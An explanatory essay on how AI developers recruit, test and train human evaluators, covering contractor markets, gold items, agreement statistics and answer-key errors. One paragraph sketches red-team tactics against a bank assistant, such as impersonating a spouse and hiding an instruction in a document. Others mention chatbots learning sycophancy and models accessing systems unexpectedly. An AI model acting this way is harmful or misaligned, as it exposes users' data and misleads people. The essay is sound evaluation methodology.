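# Filtering or training: how to get human evaluators of AI whose judgement can be trusted

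## Who judges AI systems, and how are they recruited?

Human evaluators of AI rate, grade or compare the output of an AI system. They judge whether an answer is right, whether it is better than another answer, or whether it could hurt someone. Developers use these judgements, together called the oversight signal, to train their systems and later to decide whether a system is fit for use. Many evaluators are contractors who have never met anyone at the company whose system they judge. A developer that wants good evaluators can look for people who already judge well or teach people to do so. The two methods require different resources and fail in different ways.

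### Four jobs

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write answers to a user's request, or prompt. People do four main kinds of work on them.

The simplest task is comparing two answers. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen on an empty stomach. The model writes two replies, and the evaluator picks the better one and may also say how strong the preference is.

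Writing a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, takes longer. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows a worker with the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project where hundreds of people were inventing prompts, writing the ideal response to each, and drawing up a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours, according to a fuller Chinese-language account of her work, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). For a prompt that asks for a product recall notice, the checklist might require the model numbers in the first paragraph and a telephone number for customers, and forbid any guess about the cause of the fault.

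Grading means going through such a list and marking which items an answer meets. Katya did this in her next assignment, scoring conversations between a chatbot and real users on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Other grading needs a professional. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a job listing for experienced financial advisers to audit how a model builds a portfolio, profiles a client's risk and plans retirement withdrawals.

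A red-teamer searches for harmful or faulty behaviour in an AI system. A red-teamer testing a bank's customer assistant might try to make it reveal a stranger's balance by posing as the stranger's spouse, then by breaking the request into harmless-looking pieces, then by hiding an instruction in a document the assistant will read. There is nothing to grade until one of these attempts works, so the job requires inventiveness as well as judgement.

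### What happens to a judgement

Suppose the evaluator in the ibuprofen case prefers answer A to answer B. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice as one record. Once it has many thousands of records it trains a reward model, which is a model that learns from human judgements to score AI output. In the usual set-up the reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between the two numbers, d, fixes the predicted chance that an evaluator would choose A:

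P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that the evaluator prefers A. The chance rises to about 73% if A is one point ahead and about 88% if it is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. One evaluator's choice of A has only a slight effect on the reward model, but the reward model scores vast numbers of answers that no person will read, so a taste that many evaluators share can affect many of the language model's answers.

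Evaluators' judgements affect release decisions more directly. For example, a developer might release a model only if no more than 1% of its answers about medicines are harmful. If evaluators read 1,000 answers and marked 12 as harmful, or 1.2%, the developer would delay the release. If a more lenient group marked only eight as harmful, the developer would release the same model.

### What people still do in 2026

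Language models now do much of the routine rating. Given a rubric, a model can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a handful. Some human evaluators have helped to build these automated raters. GlobalLogic, for example, supplied human raters for Google's AI products. According to 2025 reporting by WIRED, relayed by Slashdot, internal documents indicated that the firm was using the raters' work to train a Google system meant to replace them by rating responses automatically.

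People mostly judge work that can't be checked automatically. A computer can test code by running it to see whether it compiles and prints the expected output, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have tried to create one by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write strict and complete criteria for good work in their fields. A model can then apply these criteria, which reduces the number of human judgements per answer but makes each one matter more, since one badly chosen criterion affects every answer the model grades with it.

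People also still read ordinary conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, found that hundreds of contractors were rating and critiquing ChatGPT's replies to real users. Part of their task was to make the chatbot less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) and to stop it presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Developers have reason to use people to check for sycophancy, because people enjoy flattery and a system trained on users' or raters' approval may have learned to favour it.

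Some contractors review other contractors' submissions, and someone also has to write the reference answers that a developer uses to test its human and automatic raters.

### Two programmes of 100 recruits

Two invented programmes illustrate the difference between filtering evaluators and training them. Each starts with 100 recruits who, on average, get 70% of gold items right. A gold item is a test case whose answer someone, usually an expert, has fixed in advance.

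In the first programme, the manager gives every recruit a qualifying test and drops the 45 who score lowest. The rest start paid work, with gold items hidden among the real cases. Over three months, the manager drops 15 more people whose answers to the gold items show they are unreliable, and another 15 leave for their own reasons. The remaining 25 get 82% of gold items right, though no one has explained any answers to them. This is selection by attrition, which means getting good evaluators by admitting many people and keeping those who neither fail checks nor leave.

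The second programme drops nobody for a low score. Recruits spend a week learning the criteria and practising on gold items. After each item, a trainer gives them calibration feedback, explaining how their judgement differed from the experts' and why. Eight people leave, and the other 92 finish with an average score of 80%. This is deliberate training, which teaches evaluators through instruction, practice on cases with known answers, and feedback.

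| | Programme that tests and drops | Programme that teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Average on gold items at the start | 70% | 70% |
| Dropped for low scores | 60 | 0 |
| Left of their own accord | 15 | 8 |
| Evaluators at the end | 25 | 92 |
| Average at the end | 82% | 80% |

The figures are made up, and real gains could be larger or smaller on either side. They illustrate that two programmes can report nearly the same final average for different reasons. In the first, the average rose because the low scorers left, and the 25 people who remained may be no better at the work than when they arrived. In the second, individual evaluators improved. To tell which happened, an outsider needs the same people's scores from before and after the programme, and a developer that hires evaluators through an intermediary may never see those scores.

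Real programmes seldom rely on selection or training alone. A qualifying test that shows candidates the right answers afterwards also teaches them something, and people who do a job for three months tend to pick up some of it unaided. Most programmes also combine the two deliberately. To be selected, Katya had to answer an AI interviewer's questions about her CV and accept a background check and monitoring software. She received a little training for her second assignment, in an induction session held by video call 45 minutes after she had signed the contract.

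OpenAI's contractors work under a similar mix of training and filtering. According to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, contractors who review their colleagues' submissions write feedback on them and also look for people who have broken the rule against using AI, which can lead to dismissal. The reviewers' instructions include the line: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The stated reason is that people hide it better once they know what reviewers look for. This secrecy makes sense, but it is hard to combine with teaching, which requires telling people what they got wrong. Anyone who does both must decide which mistakes to explain and which to keep quiet about.

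### The contractor market

A contractor pool is a large group of people whom an intermediary hires by the task or project, with no promise of further work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the intermediaries that supply companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Their contractors include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, employees working a second job in the evenings, and people with recent advanced degrees who cannot find a job.

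Scale AI, an older firm, lost business in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale and had hired away its chief executive, and that OpenAI was phasing out its work with the company. Google planned to leave too. Scale had supplied all three, and its other customers had reason to worry that Meta would learn what they were building. Mercor gained some of the business. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a recruitment site that matched overseas engineers with technology firms, and it changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data.

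No single count covers the whole market, but figures for particular companies give a sense of scale. According to an internal document cited by Cox, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an article from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. When Mercor raised money at a $10 billion valuation in late 2025, Data Phoenix reported a similar headcount but a daily bill of just over $1.5 million, at an average of $85 an hour. The daily average per contractor therefore rose from about $50 to about $133. Longer hours, higher rates or both could explain the rise, while the number of contractors appears to have changed little.

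Mercor also advertises a network of more than 5 million experts, roughly 170 for each of its 30,000 active contractors. With so many people in reserve, an intermediary can replace a weak evaluator cheaply, while money spent on training one is lost if the project ends the next week. Katya's first project stopped two days after she began. The market therefore makes filtering easier to buy than training, but this doesn't mean that filtering produces better judgement.

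Pay has risen with the qualifications that developers ask for. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, contrasts older online gig work in rote data labelling with the professional work that became more common during 2026, such as reviewing AI-generated documents or showing how an expert approaches a problem. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, and data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. The rates below come from recruiters' advertisements, and actual earnings may be lower.

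| Occupation | Advertised hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Financial adviser | $90 to $150 | InvestmentNews |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Copywriter | from $45 | 凤凰网 |

Hiring by credential is a coarse filter. A law degree is good evidence that someone can spot a bad legal argument, but weaker evidence that they will apply a rubric consistently from day to day or notice a confident error in a fluent paragraph. Some recruits also don't get to use their credentials. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who checks AI-generated videos for clarity and visual glitches, and who feels that the job uses no journalism skills.

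### Why trust in evaluators matters now

Developers have long had a commercial interest in knowing whether their evaluators are any good. In December 2026 the question also became part of a public commitment. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic told the White House that by 31 December 2026 they would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day they are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

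The promises add dates to an accord the companies signed in September. They remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Auditors can run thousands of automated tests, but somebody will still have to decide whether a model that opened an unexpected file was breaking a rule or interpreting its instructions sensibly. Auditing firms that need such people within weeks may well recruit from the same pools as the companies they audit.

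## How can anyone tell a good evaluator from a poor one?

The two invented programmes ended with average scores of 82% and 80% on gold items. A manager who filters uses evaluators' scores on these items to decide whom to drop, while a trainer uses them to decide what to explain and to check whether the explanations worked. Both can make serious mistakes if the scores mostly reflect luck or measure something other than good judgement.

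### Accuracy on gold items

Suppose a qualifying test has 20 gold items with two possible answers each, and candidates need 16 right to pass. A candidate whose long-run accuracy is 65% has about a 12% chance of passing, and one whose long-run accuracy is 85% has about a 17% chance of failing. If 500 candidates of each kind take the test, about 60 of the weaker ones will pass and about 85 of the stronger ones will fail.

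A higher pass mark lets through fewer weak candidates but fails more strong ones. At 18 out of 20, about 1% of the weak candidates pass and about 60% of the strong ones fail. A longer test can reduce both errors. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, about 0.1% of the weak candidates pass and about 7% of the strong ones fail.

Testers describe this effect with a number called reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. Take a pool whose members are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between them. On a 20-item test, luck adds a second source of variation of about the same size. Half of the variance is then real, and the reliability is 0.5. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of a test k times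 as long from the reliability r of the original:

reliability of the longer test = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Gold items | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 180 | 0.90 |

The first 20 extra items raise reliability by 0.17, while the last 80 raise it by only 0.07. According to *A Simple Model to Determine the Efficient Duration of Exams*, the extra items should also be similar in kind to the old ones for the prediction to hold, which is realistic if the tester draws them at random from a large pool. Adding spelling questions to a test of medical judgement, for example, wouldn't make it measure medical judgement any better. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that with random drawing the formula holds in the long run even when the items test several different skills, though any single short test can differ considerably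 from the prediction.

The same formula shows how much reliability a developer gains by averaging several people's ratings of one item. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how inventively language models draw, applies it to an older collection of 11,075 drawings that people had rated for creativity. Two people's ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. By the same formula, five raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.75. A developer can therefore get reliable ratings by averaging those of unreliable raters, provided that the raters' errors are unrelated.

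Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold items should have clear answers and look like ordinary work. They also argue that a programme needs from a few tens to about a hundred of them, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. They tested gold items on 90 annotators who were comparing AI answers. Some annotators got hidden gold items with a clear winner, while others got attention checks common in surveys, such as an instruction to select the first option. The researchers compared the accuracy, on the remaining items, of annotators who passed every check and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the gold items, so these were better at picking out good annotators.

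If nearly every attentive person gets clear items right, however, those items mostly measure attention. An evaluator could pass them all and still judge badly when two answers are close, which is when a developer most needs good judgement.

Testing evaluators on close cases also takes a lot of work. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A in every comparison and 30% prefer B, and that a careful evaluator and the expert who checks them are both typical of the population. They will agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Separating 58% from 50% with any confidence takes hundreds of comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many checked items are needed to distinguish careful from careless annotators on four real sets of preference data. Three of the sets needed 100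 to 500 items per person, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth needed far fewer, because most of its comparisons had an obvious winner. An annotator might produce 1,000 judgements a week, so an expert would have to repeat a large part of the work, and somebody would then have to assess the expert.

One way is to give evaluators some of the same comparisons twice. Someone who chooses at random will repeat their choice half the time, while a careful person will nearly always repeat it, whatever their taste. This takes no expert time and suits questions on which reasonable people differ. It can't catch an evaluator who is consistently wrong, such as one who always prefers the longer answer.

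### Agreement between evaluators

When a programme has no gold items, managers often compare evaluators with each other. Beck (2023), in *Quality aspects of annotated data*, a review of research on data labelling, calls agreement with the majority an imperfect indicator of performance, along with response time. Part of the trouble is that people agree by chance. Suppose two evaluators each approve 80 out of 100 answers:

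| | Second evaluator approves | Second evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First evaluator approves** | 65 | 15 |
| **First evaluator rejects** | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 70 answers, which sounds respectable. But if both had approved 80% of the answers at random, without reading them, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% approved by both and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% rejected by both). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

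kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. According to *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025), a common convention sets the minimum for strong agreement at 0.60, though many textbooks set it at 0.80.

Real evaluators can come close to the invented pair. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined 850 pairs of people who rated forecasters' written reasoning for their predictions, each pair having at least 100 explanations in common. On the original five-point scale, their average kappa was 0.24. With the scale reduced to two categories, above 3 and not above 3, the raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but average kappa fell to 0.12. Kappa fell because the coarser scale discarded information. A 3 and a 4 are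 only one point apart on the five-point scale, but they count as complete disagreement when the cut falls between them.

Kappa can change sharply over a single answer when nearly all answers are harmless, as may be the case in safety work. If two evaluators each flag just one of 1,000 answers as harmful, and they choose different answers, they agree on 99.8% of cases but kappa is about zero. If they choose the same answer, kappa is 1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports plain percentage agreement next to the corrected figures because the latter can fall or become unstable when one label dominates. Neither number is enough alone, because percentage agreement can stay high when evaluators disagree about the rare harmful answers, while kappa exaggerates that disagreement when there are only a few of them.

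Cohen's kappa compares two people who have judged the same items. In a large contractor pool, each answer may go to a different handful of people, and many ratings use a scale instead of a yes or no. Krippendorff's alpha handles both complications, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. *CWF* (2026), a study of popular-science writing, gives it in this form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

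Suppose three evaluators rate three answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a different pair rating each answer. The first answer gets 5 and 4, the second 3 and 3, and the third 1 and 2. The squared differences within the answers are 1, 0 and 1, so the average observed disagreement is 0.67. Picking two ratings at random from all six gives an average squared difference of 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83. If the calculation instead treats the scores as unordered labels, so that 5 against 4 counts as much disagreement as 5 against 1, alpha drops to 0.29 for the same ratings. For this reason *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends weighted versions of kappa or alpha for ordered ratings, and measures of correlation or average error for continuous ones.

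Evaluators can agree and all be wrong. If ten evaluators all believe that an answer with many citations must be accurate, they will all accept an answer whose many citations are invented. Evaluators can also disagree without any of them being wrong, since on some questions people have different but defensible preferences. Measuring agreement is most useful for detecting errors, because if two evaluators give different answers to a question that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

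### Sensitivity and threshold

Accuracy also mixes two things that a trainer needs to keep apart. Sensitivity is how well an evaluator tells good cases from bad, and the threshold is how readily the evaluator calls a case bad. Suppose four people judge a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers:

| Evaluator | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
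|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Strict | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Less perceptive | 74 | 26 | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that assumes each answer produces an impression of harmfulness in the evaluator's mind, and that the evaluator flags it if the impression is strong enough. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless answers and one for harmful ones, sensitivity is the distance between the curves:

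d′ = z(share of harmful flagged) − z(share of harmless flagged)

Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. The threshold c is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A positive c means the evaluator is reluctant to flag.

Three of the four evaluators have an accuracy of 74%, so a manager who looks only at accuracy would treat them alike. The lenient and strict evaluators distinguish harmful from harmless answers as well as the balanced one does, and may only need to learn where the developer draws the line. The less perceptive evaluator already draws it in the middle, but has to learn to notice what the others notice, which is probably harder to teach.

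Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If only 1% of the answers were harmful, the lenient evaluator's accuracy would be about 97.5%, the strict one's about 50%, and someone who approved everything without reading would score 99%. A gold set for safety work therefore needs a much higher share of harmful items than ordinary traffic, and the manager should report results for harmful and harmless items separately.

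An evaluator's threshold can shift during a task. Beck's 2023 review describes an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet hateful when they had just read a more hateful one. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators also became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as a task went on. This may be rater drift, a gradual change in the standard an evaluator applies. It could also be tiredness, since someone who has stopped reading closely will miss hateful statements too. Gold items spread through the task would help distinguish the two. An evaluator whose threshold has risen flags fewer harmful and harmless items alike, while one who has lost concentration gets worse at telling them apart.

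### Stated confidence

Evaluators can also say how sure they are, which is useful if a developer wants to send doubtful cases to someone else. The usual measure of these estimates is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten answers a 90% chance of being correct, and seven are correct. The score is

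0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

This score is no better than the score from saying 50% every time. If the evaluator had said 70% for each answer, the score would have been 0.21. The evaluator would have known no more about the answers, but the stated confidence would have matched how often they were correct. This match is called probability calibration, and it differs from calibration feedback, which a trainer could use to improve it.

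A well-calibrated evaluator can still be unhelpful. One who says 70% about every answer gives the developer no idea which three to recheck. Suppose another evaluator says 100% about four of the ten answers, all of them correct, and 50% about the other six, of which three are correct. This evaluator is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.15, because all three wrong answers are among the six they doubted. In practice, ten answers are far too few to measure any of this. A manager needs many judgements at each level of confidence to distinguish a real difference between 90% and 70% from luck.

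### Estimating errors without gold items

Dawid and Skene proposed a way in 1979 to estimate each rater's errors when nobody knows the right answers. It works because a careless evaluator disagrees with the others in a different pattern from a careful one. The procedure alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the evaluators' skill:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the truth.
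2. Treat that guess as correct and work out how often each evaluator misses harmful answers and how often each one flags harmless ones.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is harmful, giving more weight to the more reliable evaluators.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers hardly change.

Suppose half of all answers are harmful, and the method has estimated that one evaluator flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, while two others each flag 60% of harmful answers and 40% of harmless ones. The first evaluator flags an answer and the other two pass it. If the answer is harmful, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the answer is harmful is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, although the majority passed it.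 In the next round, the method counts the answer as 0.8 of a harmful case and 0.2 of a harmless one when it re-estimates each evaluator's error rates.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three annotators per item, drawn from a group of experts and mediocre workers. Majority voting recovered the right label 85.4% of the time and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When the annotators' errors depended on the correct category, majority voting fell to 79.4% and Dawid-Skene to 88.1%. Dawid-Skene keeps separate error rates for each category, so it can allow for an evaluator who is strict or lenient. Giving more weight to annotators with better overall accuracy did no better than majority voting in either case.

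*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty. This makes the comparison fairer to evaluators who happen to get the hard items.

However, votes alone can fit more than one explanation. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) presents a related method for chatbot users who choose between answers from two different models. It estimates how attentive each user is from how often they pick the stronger model. Suppose a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The user might be fully attentive, with the stronger model giving the better answer in 60% of cases. Or the stronger model might always give the better answer, with the user paying attention only a fifth of the time and otherwise guessing (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%). To decide between these explanations, a developer needs outside information,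 such as a few dozen comparisons that experts have judged.

The more serious problem is a mistake that many evaluators share. Dawid-Skene assumes that evaluators err independently once the true answer is fixed. If ten people are each right 80% of the time and all ten call an answer safe, the method multiplies ten odds of 4 to 1 together and gives odds of more than a million to one that it is safe. If all ten are following the same rule of thumb, their judgements are only one piece of evidence, and the real odds are 4 to 1.

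*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence assigns near certainty to the wrong answer, even though it is given each annotator's exact accuracy. The paper also proves that, even when every judge does better than chance, the method can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote. The work is mainly about language models acting as judges, which share training data and prompts. Independence is doubtful for people too, because contractors share instructions and sometimes tips, and Beck's review notes that annotators exchange strategies in online forums.

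Shared mistakes can also make the best evaluator look like the worst. Suppose five people check 100 medical answers, 20 of which rest on invented citations. Four approve all 20 without looking up the citations, while the fifth looks them up and rejects all 20. All five are right about the other 80. Judged by the consensus, the four are 100% accurate and the fifth 80%, which is the reverse of their true accuracy. Dawid-Skene would start from the majority vote and stay there, because the four match it perfectly. Filtering on these estimates would remove the only person who checked the citations, and training on them would teach that person to stop checking.

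Dawid-Skene also assumes every item has one true answer, so it treats real differences of opinion as error, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out.

Adding gold items helps with several of these problems. *VGGSounder* (2025), a collection of video clips labelled with what people can see and hear in them, fixed the answers to a trusted set of items and used them to set each annotator's starting error rates before running Dawid-Skene on the rest. In the citation example, a few gold items with invented citations would show that the fifth evaluator was right, provided whoever wrote the answer key had looked up the citations.

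### Errors in the answer key

Expert answer keys, often called "gold", contain errors more often than that label implies. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. Each answer was a hard-to-guess number or short sequence of numbers, so grading required almost no judgement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several of the problems. When the researchers went back to the experts about these, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answers matched the corrected ones in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. An automated check after the final runs also found two questions that left a convention unstated, so that more than one answer was defensible.

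The problem is larger in some widely used tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physics faculty and graduate researchers to recheck questions in their own subfields from six physics benchmarks. They found that of 308 apparent errors by a leading model, 194 came from faulty questions or answer keys, 95 were correct answers that graders had rejected, and only 19 were real mistakes. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Another question was ambiguous between two standard conventions that give answers differing by a factor of four.

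These figures don't mean that 63% of all physics answer keys are wrong, because for four of the six benchmarks the physicists checked only questions on which every one of the model's attempts had been marked as a failure, and faulty keys are more common among those. Still, they had to discard 86 of the 202 physics questions (43%) from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test written by experts. Checking only the failures can also miss faulty keys, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key counts as a success and isn't checked.

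A few wrong answer keys can make a short test reject many good evaluators. The qualifying test described earlier has 20 two-choice items and a pass mark of 16. If two of its keys are wrong, a good candidate who is right 85% of the time fails about 45% of the time, up from 17%, because they lose a point whenever they answer either of those items correctly. A weaker candidate who is right 65% of the time passes about 7% of the time, down from 12%.

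Errors in an answer key do a different kind of damage in a training programme, where trainers use the key to explain evaluators' mistakes. An evaluator who was right about an item may learn to get it wrong, and will then get similar cases wrong in the real work. The programme's records would show this as an improvement, because the evaluator's answers now match the key.

In both physics studies, the faulty keys were found because someone took a strong performer's "wrong" answers back to an expert and asked who was right. A manager can do the same with gold items that the best evaluators often miss, and can let evaluators challenge a marking with reasons. Someone should also recheck a random sample of the items that everybody gets right, because if the evaluators and the key share a mistake, it will never show up as a disagreement.

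## How much can filtering improve a pool?

Even with a sound answer key, filtering can only select for skill that candidates already have. The gain depends on how much candidates differ in skill, how well the test measures that skill, and how many candidates the manager can turn away and still have enough evaluators.

### The gain from keeping the top scorers

Let σ be the standard deviation of skill in the pool, and ρ the correlation between test scores and skill, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The manager keeps the top-scoring fraction p. If skill and test scores both follow bell curves, the people kept are on average better than the pool by

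gain = ρσ × φ(z) / p

Here z is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average score, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For the top 20%, z is 0.84 and φ(z) is 0.28, so those who pass score an average of 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.40 standard deviations above the pool's average. Their average skill is only 1.40ρ standard deviations above the pool's, a gain of 1.40ρσ, because part of the score reflects luck or abilities that the job doesn't need.

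The next table applies the formula to the pool described earlier, whose members get 70% of gold items right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Share kept | Applicants per place | φ(z)/p | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 2.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 20% | 5 | 1.40 | 4.2 points | 9.8 points |
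| 10% | 10 | 1.75 | 5.3 points | 12.3 points |
| 5% | 20 | 2.06 | 6.2 points | 14.4 points |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | 8.0 points | 18.7 points |

Doubling the number of applicants per place from five to ten raises the gain by only a quarter, while doubling ρ doubles it. A manager with two applicants per place and a good test gains 5.6 points, slightly more than the 5.3 points gained by one with ten applicants per place and a poor test. An intermediary's network of millions is therefore less useful than it sounds unless the intermediary also has a good test.

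### How good are real tests?

ρ can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability, even if the gold items measure exactly the skill the job requires. The 20-item test has a reliability of 0.5, so its ρ is at most 0.71. It will be lower if the paid work differs from the test.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average correlations between common hiring methods and later job performance, which give an idea of what employers achieve in practice. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each correlation.

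| Method | ρ | Gain from keeping the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.59σ |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.56σ |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.46σ |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.27σ |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.10σ |

Keeping the most experienced 1% of applicants would gain about 0.19σ, less than keeping the half who do best in a structured interview (0.34σ). These are averages over many occupations, and results vary a lot between settings. In about one setting in ten, the correlation for structured interviews is below 0.18.

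Several of these figures are much lower than older estimates. A widely cited 1998 summary, for example, put the figure for work samples at 0.54. The difference comes largely from how researchers corrected for range restriction, a statistical problem that an AI developer could also run into. Suppose a test has a ρ of 0.5 among all applicants and a manager hires the top 20%. The people hired have similar test scores, so among them the correlation between score and skill is only about 0.26. If the manager then checks the test against their later work, he or she may conclude that it is nearly useless. Researchers can correct for this, but Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers applied large corrections to studies of existing employees, where the restriction was usually small, and so made many tests look better than they were.

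Qualification tests for annotators vary a lot in strictness. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, 24 of 33 crowd workers passed a ten-item test. Keeping 73% of candidates raises the average by 0.46ρσ, or about 2 points in the example pool if ρ is 0.5. A test like this mainly removes people who are careless or unable to do the task.

A stricter test doesn't always improve the pool much more. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) tried adding three questions to its pretest that asked candidates which of two recordings better expressed an emotion. It left these questions out of the final version and concluded that overly complex screening could reduce the number of annotators without making the annotations much more reliable.

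Harder questions worked better in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, gave workers an easy or a difficult qualification test and then an easy or a difficult task. Workers who took the difficult test were more accurate on either task. Workers with the site's own "Masters" qualification did better on the easy task, but on the difficult one they were less accurate than people who had passed a qualification test. The formula would predict a gain whether a harder test sorts people better or simply lets fewer through.

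### Regression to the mean

People chosen for a high score tend to score lower next time, because part of the first score was luck. This is regression to the mean. On the 20-item test, the top 20% of the example pool average about 90%. Their true average is only about 80%, and that is roughly what they will get on a fresh test. If r is the test's reliability, then

expected next score = pool average + r × (first score − pool average)

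which gives 70 + 0.5 × (90 − 70) = 80. A manager who sees the drop might wrongly decide that the new evaluators have become lazy.

The same effect can make training look better than it is. The bottom 20% of the pool average about 50% on the first test and will average about 60% on the next one, even without any lessons. A trainer who gives lessons only to low scorers would seem to have raised their accuracy by ten points. To measure how much the lessons helped, the trainer needs a similar group of low scorers who get no lessons.

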